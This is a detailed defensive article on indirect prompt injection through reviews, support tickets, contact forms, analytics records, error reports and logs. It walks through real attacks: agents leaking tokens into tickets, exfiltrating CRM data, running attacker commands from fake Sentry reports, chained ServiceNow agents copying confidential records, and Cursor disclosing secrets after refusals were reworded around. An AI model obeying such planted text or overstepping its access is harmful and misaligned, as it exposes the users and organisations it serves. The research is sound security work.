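If a shop's chatbot places a customer review in the system message, directly after the shop's instructions, the review carries the same label as those instructions. A model trained to obey system messages has little reason to treat them differently. The chatbot can instead place the review under a label that identifies it as data.

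Kaya and colleagues measured the difference on a simulated chatbot for Nalgene, a water bottle maker, using 35 product pages from its site. The chatbot had a web search tool and instructions on when to use it. The planted comment praised a bottle by name and then demanded a search for a competing brand, Hydro Flask. A simulated customer asked about the bottle. The researchers counted the attack as successful only if the chatbot searched for the competitor and included links from the results in its answer.

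The researchers tested this on 11 models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google. They based their three system prompts on ones they had extracted from live chatbots. A basic prompt set no strict limits, a hardened one forbade tasks outside the chatbot's role, and a third also forbade programming. They inserted the retrieved text in five ways: at the end of the system prompt, or as a separate system, assistant, user or tool message. The separate system message was possible only with OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's and Google's accept only one system message. The researchers tried each method with the text plain and with it wrapped in tags that marked it as data, and ran each combination ten times, for 2,940 runs in all.

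Average success rates for the first two prompts were as follows. Results for the third were similar to those for the hardened one.

| Where the retrieved text went | Basic prompt, plain | Basic prompt, wrapped | Hardened prompt, plain | Hardened prompt, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41% | 39% | 35% | 30% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI only) | 38% | 8% | 24% | 2% |
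| Assistant message | 15% | 18% | 10% | 21% |
| User message | 31% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| Tool message | 13% | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The tool role did best overall. On OpenAI's models alone, it had a lower rate than the separate system message in every column. The separate system message has the lower overall rate in two of the wrapped columns only because its row leaves out Google's models, which were the easiest to attack.

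Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When the plain comment came at the end of the system prompt, o4-mini followed it in 9 or 10 of 10 runs, depending on the prompt, but it never followed the same comment in a tool result. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the comment in 7 to 9 runs when it was in the system prompt and in at most one when it was in a tool result. Six models, including the smallest and oldest in the set, never followed the appended comment. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following additional instructions in a system prompt, including ones that shouldn't be there. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

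The recommended tool role was the worse option for GPT-4.1-mini, which never followed the appended comment but followed the plain tool version in 3 to 6 of 10 runs. Wrapping the text in tags mostly helped OpenAI's models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a wrapped tool result in 6 to 8 of 10 runs, compared with 2 to 5 for a plain one. The tool role is a sensible default, but a plugin's maker would still need to test it on each model the plugin supports.

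Even with a hardened prompt and the tool role, roughly 5% to 10% of attacks succeeded. A determined attacker could probably do better. The researchers tried five wordings and used the most effective, but in a smaller follow-up, blunter wordings sometimes worked about four times as often.

### Newer models

All 11 models came out in 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations. Two studies from 2026 compared roles on more recent models, though neither tested a site chatbot with an index of pages.

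In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 728 combinations of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal, in settings such as office work, travel and banking. The attacker's goal appeared in a tool result in one condition and at the end of the user's own request in another.

| Model | Success through a tool result | Success through the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 54.0% |
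| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 74.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 65.5% |

The right-hand column indicates how much authority a stranger's review could gain if a plugin inserted it in the user's message. It doesn't measure a security failure in the usual sense, because a model that carries out a request in its user's message is normally doing its job. The gap is very large for the first four models. DeepSeek V3.2 made no distinction, so a plugin running on it would gain almost nothing from using the correct label.

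*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) found a similar pattern in software that people use. OpenClaw, an agent that can work with its owner's files, email and chat accounts, puts messages from anyone in a group chat under the user role, and text from web pages and documents under a tool role. Instructions that a stranger posted in a group chat succeeded in all 15 test cases on each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Instructions in an online tutorial failed in all 50 cases on four of the models and succeeded in 20% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For instructions in a local document, the success rate ranged from 0% to 50%. The group messages addressed the agent by name and the other instructions didn't, so the role can't account for the whole difference in success rates.

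The protection from the tool label also varies. Sehwag and colleagues also gave agents a tool for requesting missing details from the user, so that the answer came back as a tool result. When they put the attacker's goal into that answer, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, against 2.2% for an ordinary tool result, and 12.0% of the time on GPT-5.4, against zero. Models are apparently more likely to follow instructions in a tool result when they requested the information and the task requires it. A help chat depends on retrieved passages in much the same way, though the researchers did not test that case.

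The wording of the planted text also affects how often an attack succeeds. Ye and colleagues put 212 different introductions around a single command, some of which stated that the command came from the user. These statements made the models' internal activations look more like those for real user text, and the attacks succeeded more often. Anyone who can write a review on a site can include such a statement in it.

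A planted review may mislead a chatbot without containing an instruction. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested a consumer shopping assistant, whose default model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with false claims that favoured a more expensive product, such as that the cheaper one had been retired. When the testers pasted such a claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it and recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a page containing the same sentence, it acted on the claim. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results doesn't address this, because the sentence contains no instruction. A help chat is meant to repeat facts from the shop's pages, and a review stating that the shop has withdrawn a certain brake pad looks like one of those facts.

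### Keeping reviews out of the index

The most direct remedy is not to index reviews. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a furniture retailer's chatbot and considers injection through its stored documents unlikely because it assumes they include no product reviews. If there are too many documents to check by hand, it suggests running an injection detector on them. A plugin that crawls whole pages first has to work out which parts visitors wrote.

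Kaya and colleagues built a program called UGCBuster to find user-generated content (UGC) on a site's pages. Sites usually put all their comments in the same kind of HTML container, so the program groups the text on a page by its position in the HTML tree. It then uses a language model to pick out the groups that look like visitors' writing, based on signs such as usernames, dates and question-and-answer threads. Finally, it finds the larger container that holds each of these groups, merges any containers that overlap and gives each one a confidence score. The site's owner can leave those containers out of the index, check them by hand, or include them inside tags and under the tool role.

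The researchers tested UGCBuster on three pages from each of ten shopping sites, including some with untidy or outdated HTML. It found the right containers every time and wrongly flagged one other part of a page. Each page cost about $0.05, so a shop with 2,000 product pages would pay around $100 to process them all. It could probably pay much less, since product pages on one site tend to share a layout.

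The results come from only thirty pages, all from shops, and may not carry over to a site that publishes guest articles in the same containers as its own articles. UGCBuster's language model also has to read the reviews to classify them, so an attacker might write a review that passes for the shop's own product description. The researchers didn't test this, and the paper's conference reviewers noted that it is unclear how well the defences would work against attackers who adapt to them.

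Leaving reviews out also makes the chatbot less useful, because customers often want to know what other buyers thought. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a compromise for shopping agents. The system reduces each review to two whole numbers, which rate its support for the product and its relevance, and passes them to the agent that chooses the product. A whole number can't carry an instruction, although a dishonest review can still raise or lower the score. A chatbot built this way could report that most buyers like a saddle but couldn't explain why.

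Cleaning the text before indexing it is cheaper but helps less against instructions planted in reviews. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, ran 6,200 test pages styled as social media posts through a retrieval pipeline with older open models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Without defences, the models followed the planted instruction for 24.9% of questions. Removing hidden HTML reduced this to 13.1%. Also removing invisible characters and requiring a citation for every sentence of the answer reduced it to 4.7%.

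Removing hidden HTML would help a shop less, because most reviewers can't post it. Invisible characters may still get through a review form, because a computer treats them as ordinary text. Removing them cut the success rate of attacks that relied on them from 23.2% to 7.8%. With all the defences on, about half of the remaining failures involved instructions in plain view, which are what a reviewer would most likely write.

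### Hardening the tool instructions

Kaya and colleagues designed their other remedy for cases where some planted text gets through. In their experiments, system prompts that told the chatbot to stick to its job gave its tools only limited protection. They therefore had a language model rewrite each tool's instructions, adding a general rule to ignore any text with instructions to use the tool or change its inputs, and specific rules for each tool. The notification tool, for example, could use only the channel and topics that the site's developer set.

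When the researchers repeated their experiments with the new instructions, attack success fell by 40% to 75%. For an attack that had worked in 40 runs out of 100, this would leave between 10 and 24 successes. To make the change, a plugin's maker only has to replace some default text. But the rules are still instructions that a model may fail to follow, and they don't stop a chatbot from repeating a false claim, which requires no tool. For the notification tool, a plugin could set the channel in ordinary code instead of letting the model choose it, which would remove that risk.

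### How the vendors responded

Kaya and colleagues reported the indirect injection risk to the makers of the two most widely used plugins. Neither had acted on it when the researchers published in November 2025. The maker of the most popular plugin was much quicker to fix another flaw the researchers reported, which let visitors forge the conversation history (a form of direct injection). It also adopted stricter system prompts, but its default tool instructions remained easy to hijack.

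A shop owner who uses one of these plugins can repeat the researchers' exposure test without technical knowledge by asking the chatbot what a particular customer disliked about a product. A detailed, correct answer means the chatbot has access to the reviews. A refusal is inconclusive, because the chatbot's instructions may forbid it to discuss customers while its index still contains their reviews.

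## Support tickets, contact forms and other messages from strangers

A business has to accept messages from strangers. The bicycle shop can limit reviews to people who have bought something, but the same rule on its contact form would turn away anyone with a question before buying. Messages from the form go to an internal system, such as a table of tickets, a help-desk product or a list of sales leads, where an employee or an employee's agent reads them. Surveys of the web don't count these messages because the public can't see them.

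The agent that reads a ticket usually has far more authority than the person who sent it. It may be able to look up every order and change records, because its user's job requires it, whereas a planted review reaches a shopper's agent with no special rights on the shop's site, or a help chat that often has no tools. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) note in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a report from the security company Cato Networks, that most organisations assume a clear boundary between the outsiders who submit tickets and the staff who handle them. An agent that processes a ticket with a staff member's permissions breaks that boundary. The attacker also doesn't need to lure anyone to a page, because staff read tickets as part of their job.

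### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase supplies databases to people who build websites and apps. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis set up a demonstration support system on a Supabase database to show how one ticket could leak private data.

The database used row-level security, which checks each row of a table against a set of rules before a user can read or change it. A typical rule lets customers see only the messages in their own tickets. Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, describes the three database roles involved:

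| Role | Who used it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| `anon` | A customer, through the public support form | Creating their own ticket and messages |
| `support` | A human support worker | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| `service_role` | The developer's coding agent, through Supabase's MCP server | Running any command on any table, because row-level security does not apply to this role |

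The coding agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Willison, who quotes General Analysis's account, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker, acting as a customer, filed a ticket with instructions addressed to the coding agent.
2. The developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. Cursor queried the database as `service_role`, and the ticket's text entered its context as part of the result.
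4. Following the planted instructions, Cursor read a private table of integration tokens, the keys that let a company's software connect to other services.
5. Cursor added the tokens to the attacker's ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read.

The database enforced every rule correctly. Customers may file tickets, `service_role` may read any table and add a message to any ticket, and customers may read the messages in their own tickets. Row-level security checks which role is making the query and which row it requests. It can't detect that a customer's text prompted the query, or that a new message contains data from a table the customer may not open. Pomerium calls this a classic confused deputy.

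In a Hacker News discussion, a co-founder of General Analysis named three causes of the attack: unsanitised text in the agent's context, models that can't tell instructions from data, and an agent with too much access. Developers have the most control over the third. If Cursor had used the `support` role, it could not have read the tokens. But that role can read other customers' tickets, so a malicious ticket could still have made Cursor copy one customer's complaint into another's thread.

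### Supabase's response

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News in July 2025. A few weeks earlier, the company had begun recommending read-only access in its documentation and wrapping query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions inside them. The engineer reported that the published attacks then stopped working, even on weaker models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, but called the changes mitigations and said prompt injection was generally unsolved. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process.

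In the same discussion, Willison argued that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security. Contact forms illustrate his point well, because sending another message costs almost nothing. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each message had a 1% chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once with 10 messages and 63% with 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that ignores one message will probably ignore a near-copy, but an attacker can vary the wording.

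Supabase replied more fully in September, in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP and that the protocol does not bypass row-level security, but it conceded that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. It also said that wrapping the results and experimenting with classifiers to spot dangerous content had reduced the risk but not eliminated it.

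Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live records of real customers), but to use a test database or an anonymised copy instead. A copy may still contain a planted ticket, but an agent confined to it has no real secrets to read, and anything it writes stays in the copy, where the attacker can't see it. Supabase acknowledges, however, that many people who build software with AI have only a live database and no security team.

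The server offers them a read-only mode, a setting that limits it to one project, and switches to turn off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration at its last step, because Cursor could not have added a message to the ticket. However, Willison warned in the forum discussion that a read-only server can still leak data if the same agent has another tool that sends emails or makes web requests. The bicycle shop's developer has such a combination, because the agent can also write to the public code repository.

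Supabase also recommends leaving manual approval on for each tool call, but warns that users tire of it and that part of a request may be off screen. Its planned measures included access tokens limited to particular tools and data. They also included an MCP server that works through PostgREST, the layer that handles web requests to the database, and would apply a project's existing permissions and row-level rules to the agent. Of all the measures, this server comes closest to fixing the main problem in the demonstration, where the agent could do so much damage because it was exempt from those rules.

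### Salesforce's lead form

Data can also leak without the agent writing to a database. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a contact form on a company's website and saves each submission as a sales lead in the company's customer records. Employees can then ask about the lead through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Noma Security found that a hostile submission could make such an agent leak other customers' data, and called the flaw ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and it received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) puts the limit of the form's description field at around 42,000 characters, which is enough for several pages of instructions.

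The attack began when an employee asked the agent about the lead. The agent collected other leads' email addresses from the customer records, then ended its answer with an image whose URL contained them. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the browser sent the email addresses to the attacker's server.

Salesforce had defended against this with a content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load images from. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers registered it, Willison explains in *ForcedLeak*. Salesforce then released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, a spokesperson told the news site Salesforce Ben. The company began enforcing its list of trusted addresses for agents on 8 September 2025. This blocked the route Noma had used to send data out, but strangers' text still reached the agent.

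In April 2026 Capsule Security published an attack on Agentforce that also started with a public lead form. This time the agent emailed the lead data out, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Claw Times (2026), citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce said it had fixed "the specific scenario described" and now required a person to confirm agents' email actions by default.

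Five months later, Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported another set of weaknesses, called SalesBleed, that let data out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If software looks up a name that ends in an attacker's domain, the attacker's server receives the whole name, including any data placed at the front. Researchers had now found three ways to get data out of Agentforce in about fourteen months, and blocking them one at a time works only if the vendor thinks of every one.

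Capsule found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Text entered in a SharePoint form could trigger a connected agent and make it send customer data to an outside email address. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, but Capsule said the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking, according to Claw Times.

The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection, a failure to neutralise special elements in a command. Escaping is the usual remedy for command injection, but it helps little with form submissions, just as it helps little with comments.

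### Tickets in help-desk software

The agent in the Supabase demonstration had unlimited access to the database, but an attack can also work with an employee's normal permissions. Atlassian, which makes the help desk Jira Service Management, released an MCP server in May 2025 so that customers could connect AI tools to its products. Waizel and colleagues posed as an outsider and submitted a malicious ticket to the help desk. A support engineer then used Claude, connected through that server, to process the ticket. The model fetched internal data with the engineer's permissions and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it without ever having access to the MCP server.

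Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is not enough. The engineer was allowed to read the internal data and reply to the ticket, and the attack needed only those two permissions.

Waizel and colleagues also describe an attack, which they did not test, that doesn't require sending data out through the ticket. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and submits a request with planted instructions. When a product manager uses an AI tool to answer it, the tool posts a comment on every open issue, linking to a fake internal document. A colleague opens the link the next day, and the page installs malware. The colleague has little reason to suspect the comment because it appears on their own issue and looks like a routine maintenance notice.

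Atlassian tells customers that connecting such tools to its products is their own choice. It advises them to give the AI minimal access, require human approval before any action that changes data, and log everything the AI does. Cato, which sells software for controlling AI tools, suggests a rule that blocks or flags any tool call that creates, adds or edits something.

Either measure could stop the demonstrated attack if the engineer had only wanted a summary, because a request to edit the ticket would look out of place. But an engineer who had asked the agent to draft and post a reply would expect that request, and would have to read the whole reply to notice the internal data in it.

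Software can also carry a stranger's message to an employee who doesn't normally deal with the public. Many companies automatically copy tickets from a help desk such as Zendesk into Jira, where their developers track work. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how an email to a support address can become a Zendesk ticket, then a Jira issue, and then part of the context that Cursor, an AI code editor, uses when helping a developer. By then the developer may not know that an outsider wrote it.

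Zenity first used a ticket to ask Cursor for the access keys stored in the developer's code, and Cursor refused. When Zenity used an innocent word instead of naming the keys, Cursor found a secret token and disclosed it. An attacker could collect the token through a web request or through a comment on the Jira issue, since some companies automatically copy those comments back to Zendesk. Cursor had to be in auto-run mode to do this without the developer's approval, a setting Zenity says is common because approving every call is exhausting.

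A second test targeted dummy cloud credentials outside the project's folder. Cursor rejected several attempts, then found the credentials after the researcher disguised the request as troubleshooting. A setting meant to protect files outside the project was on but did not prevent Cursor from reading them. The researcher had turned auto-run off for this test, so Cursor stopped for approval before sending anything.

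Cursor's makers replied on 30 June 2025 that this was a known issue. They recommended connecting only to MCP servers with trusted content and listing sensitive files in `.cursorignore` so that Cursor ignores them. Zenity Labs regards that file as only a best-effort control. The advice about trusted content rules out any Jira project that receives support emails, but a developer may not realise that theirs does. Zenity therefore recommends tracing each server's data to its original source. A company could also set the software that copies tickets to label every issue that came from outside the company, so that agents can skip those issues or handle them with fewer tools.

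None of these demonstrations includes a success rate. They show that an attack worked at least once, sometimes after several failures, on products that have since changed. Sehwag and colleagues found that newer models resist simple injections in tool results much better, but the Salesforce weaknesses reported in September 2026 show that the problem remains.

### One model to read, another to act

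In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter called tptacek proposed a different design, in which one model would read the tickets without access to any tools and a second would run database commands without seeing the tickets. Ordinary code between them would enforce conditions that must hold whatever the first model writes. This isn't possible in Cursor, where one context does both jobs, so tptacek considered it "insane" to connect Cursor to a production database. A company that builds its own ticket software could use this design.

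Separate models don't help much if they can send each other free text, as Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed in a test of ServiceNow's software, which large organisations use to manage internal requests and incidents. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can look for other agents on the same team and ask them for help, and by default ServiceNow puts agents deployed in the same channel on one team.

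Costello set up one agent that could read and categorise tickets and another that could read, create and update records. A user who was not allowed to read other people's tickets then filed a ticket containing planted instructions. When an administrator had the first agent handle the ticket, it could not carry out the instructions alone, so it called the second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket.

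The agents had the administrator's privileges because, by default, they run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got one agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and another to email records to an outside address. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello recommends requiring approval for tools that change records or send emails, and grouping agents into small teams so that a harmless agent can't call on a powerful one.

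ServiceNow had divided the work for convenience and had no code checking what passed between the agents, so Costello's attack doesn't refute tptacek's proposal. It shows why the code in the middle is necessary. At the bicycle shop, the result would depend on what that code lets through:

| What the reading model passes on | What the code can check | What a hostile ticket could still do |
|---|---|---|
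| One of six categories and one of three urgency levels | Both values are on the lists | Get itself sent to the wrong queue or marked urgent |
| An order number | The order belongs to the sender's verified account | Point to the wrong one of the sender's own orders |
| A short summary in free text | The length, and little else | Pass an instruction to the model with database access |

With only the first row, the reading model has 18 possible outputs. An attacker who completely controls the model can only choose among them, and none is a request for a table of tokens. The order number is safe only if the code checks who owns the order. Without that check, an attacker could put another customer's order number in a ticket and receive the order's details in the reply. The summary would undo most of the protection, because the second model would again be reading text that an attacker can influence.

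The code will also reject or simplify harmless messages. tptacek accepts this, but another commenter, TeMPOraL, replied that it defeats the reason people want language models in such systems. The loss is small when sorting tickets into queues. A developer who wants to know what customers are complaining about needs their actual words, but the software can show the developer those words without giving them to the model that has database access.

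A commenter called saurik raised a more serious objection: it is a mistake to focus on tickets, because customers' text is all over the database. Someone could put instructions in the second line of a shipping address, and a model with database access would read them while looking up the order. The code would therefore also have to check query results, or leave out every column that customers can fill in. saurik would either have a person read and approve every database command before the model runs it, or give the model much finer permissions, since no company would let a support worker run arbitrary commands.

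A stranger can also leave a message in the description field of a bank transfer. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant in the app of Bunq, an online bank with over 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and the instructions could make it show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attack would have worked even if the model with database access never saw strangers' text, because it needed only a model that reads the description and writes the answer.

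## Analytics records and error reports that anyone can send

A visitor can also get text into a company's systems without writing to anyone. Many sites load a script from an analytics or error-tracking company. The script makes each visitor's browser report which page it opened, where the visitor came from and whether anything crashed. Many employees who used to look at these records in charts and lists now ask an agent about them, and the agent reads whatever outsiders put there. Some of these scripts can also alter the page, but this attack doesn't depend on that.

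### A key that anyone may use

The reports come from people who haven't logged in, so the receiving server can't require a password. Instead, the script includes a key that identifies the account each report belongs to. In Sentry, a widely used error tracker, this key is part of the Data Source Name (DSN), a web address that also contains the server's name and the project's number. Anyone can find the DSN by viewing the page's source code.

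Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says a DSN is safe to keep public because it lets people submit new events but not read anything. It acknowledges that any user can send events "with any information they want", but describes this as rare. Sentry's help centre article *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says a public key is not a vulnerability, because someone who has it can't read, change or delete data.

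This made sense when only people read the reports, because a false one did little more than waste their time. *DSN private/public*, an older answer on Sentry's forum, describes sending events to the account as the worst thing anyone could do with the key, and adds that all analytics services have this problem. The key still doesn't let an attacker read data, but an attacker can now use it to plant instructions for an agent that has access to private data.

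### From a search box to an agent's report

Matomo, an analytics program that companies often run on their own servers, has an MCP server that lets agents query its records. Its *Security considerations for the MCP Server* warns customers that visitors can influence many of the stored values. The table below covers most of the fields on Matomo's list and adds the browser's identification.

| Field | What it normally contains | How an outsider can change it |
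|---|---|---|
| Page title | The title of the page the visitor opened | Send a false report directly to the analytics server |
| Page address | The page's URL | Add text to the end of the address before opening it |
| Referrer | The page that linked to the site | Send a false report |
| Campaign tags | The advert or newsletter that brought the visitor | Edit the tags in the link |
| Search terms | Words typed into the site's search box | Type anything |
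| Event names | Actions such as "added to basket" | Send a false report |
| Browser identification | The browser's name and version | Change a browser setting |

Analytics programs usually convert the browser's identification to a known name such as Firefox, which removes any added sentence. Ordinary server logs tend to keep the original text.

Suppose the bicycle shop uses Matomo, and an attacker types an instruction into the shop's search box. The analytics script copies the search term from the results page's address and sends it to the Matomo server, which stores it with the date and the shop's account number. A month later, the shop's owner asks an agent what customers searched for without finding it. The agent requests the list through MCP, and the attacker's instruction enters its context along with "tubeless valves" and "child seat". A single odd search would normally rank far below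 popular ones, but an attacker can repeat it as often as necessary. It's even easier to get an instruction onto a list of failed searches, because it won't match any product.

Matomo distinguishes three levels of risk, depending on the agent's tools:

| Risk | What the agent can do | What a planted value could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Read analytics reports | False conclusions, or repetition of the planted text |
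| Medium | Also change things in Matomo | Deleted records, altered settings or misleading notes in reports |
| High | Also use other tools, such as email, chat or customer records | Data sent to outsiders, or damage in the other systems |

A read-only Matomo server still belongs in the bottom row if the agent can also send emails. Even at the low level, a false conclusion can be expensive if the owner uses it to decide where to spend the advertising budget. Matomo calls injection through analytics data "theoretically possible" and gives no measurements. The evidence that agents act on such text comes from error reports and logs.

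### Agentjacking

An agent that investigates errors is usually a coding agent, which can run commands on the developer's computer. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) showed how to take advantage of this through Sentry, and named the attack "Agentjacking". It works as follows:

1. The attacker copies the DSN from a company's website.
2. The attacker sends Sentry a report of a crash that never happened.
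3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
4. The agent fetches the false report through Sentry's MCP server.
5. The agent runs a command from the report, which downloads the attacker's program and starts it with the developer's permissions.

The program could then collect the developer's cloud keys, code-repository tokens and other credentials. The Sentry server only supplied the text, and the agent ran the command with a separate tool that the developer had given it for ordinary work.

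The false report was convincing because Sentry's server returns errors as Markdown, a plain-text format in which ordinary characters mark headings and code blocks. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that Tenet put Markdown into the error message and the names of some data fields. In the server's output, the injected headings looked the same as those from Sentry's own template. One heading introduced a "Resolution" section, which presented the attacker's command as the recommended next step. Such a section would be useful to a developer or agent trying to fix an error.

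Tenet also tried telling the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they ran the command anyway. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's Barak Sternberg said that an agent finds the planted fix through its own investigation, so it treats the fix as its own conclusion and never applies the warning about outside data. This explanation is plausible, but he cited no experiment that tests it.

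### What the figures count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public DSNs accepted false reports, so an attacker could deliver text to any of them. The full attack works only if someone at the organisation has connected an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands, and Tenet's figure doesn't show how many meet that condition.

Tenet Security also saw more than 100 agents act on its reports by running a harmless program that Tenet had written for the test. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the agents were at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion.

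News coverage most often repeated the 85% success rate. Infosecurity Magazine presents it as the rate across the most popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. A developer's blog post, *Agentjacking* (2026), describes it more precisely as the share of attack attempts in which the agent ran the code. Neither gives the number of attempts or explains why the rest failed. The percentage can't refer to the 2,388 organisations, because then about 2,000 of them would have run Tenet's program. Without a breakdown, readers also can't tell how much the success rate depended on the model and how much on settings, such as whether the agent needed approval to run a command.

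The rate is still surprisingly high compared with the results of Sehwag and colleagues, whose injections through tool results rarely succeeded on the strongest models. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that Tenet's text offered a solution to the problem the agent was working on, while a typical benchmark injection asks for something unrelated.

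### The dispute over who should fix it

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's test. This account of Sentry's position comes from Tenet. The blog post *Agentjacking* noted that Sentry had made no statement of its own as of mid-June.

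Sentry has a reasonable case, because it can't distinguish a real crash from an invented one when both arrive as text from a stranger's browser. The harmful command also runs on a customer's computer, in an agent that Sentry didn't build or configure. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Sentry's MCP server is described in its code repository as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop, which implies that a person checks what the agent does. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says Sentry recommends middleware, software placed between the error tracker and the agent, as the only defence. Tenet Security itself calls the flaw a limitation of the models that nobody can simply patch.

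Tenet objects that a filter for one string stops only one version of the attack, and others can still arrive by the same route. In the TechSpective interview, Sternberg compared the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when the industry took years to agree which security tasks belonged to the provider and which to the customer. In his view, Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with an error report, and a model provider such as Anthropic knows too little about the customer's business to tell a legitimate software installation from a malicious one. He doesn't think this excuses either company.

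Sentry can't verify that a crash happened, but it controls how its MCP server presents the report. It could mark the parts that came from a browser and prevent Markdown in those parts from producing headings. Supabase reported success with a similar change to its database results. An attacker could still describe a convincing fake fix in plain sentences, so the change would make the attack harder but not prevent it.

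Sentry also has its own agent, called Seer. Tenet presented its research at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. A short summary by Forkast says the researchers compromised Seer with false error data, and that Seer's recommendations then passed into Cursor. If so, Sentry can't leave that part of the problem to its customers, because it supplies both the reports and the agent that reads them.

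### Logs that quote visitors

A company that accepts no reports from browsers still has visitors' text in its logs. When unexpected input causes an error, a program typically includes the input in the error message so that developers can see what went wrong. The company's own server writes the log entry, so an outsider can get text into the log without a key or any access to it.

Forkast describes a case from the same DEF CON talk in which the text came from requests that Cloudflare's firewall had blocked. The firewall kept the requests from reaching the website but recorded each one, including the attacker's text. When a developer asked an agent to look into a Cloudflare problem, the agent read those records and used its own tools to redirect the site's traffic.

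The most detailed measurements come from *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a benchmark for agents that debug cloud systems. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and 10 harmless controls and stored them on Amazon's cloud service in realistic server logs, incident reports, software build output and similar records. Eight models investigated the records using tools for reading them and running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect. Each model read each attack text five times under each set of instructions, for a total of 160 runs per model per set.

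The system prompt in the standard condition said that the agent could run commands to investigate and fix problems. A more cautious version told it to report its findings without fixing anything. Shah recorded whether the first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one and, separately, whether the model tried to run any dangerous command.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command despite being told to make no fixes |
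|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |

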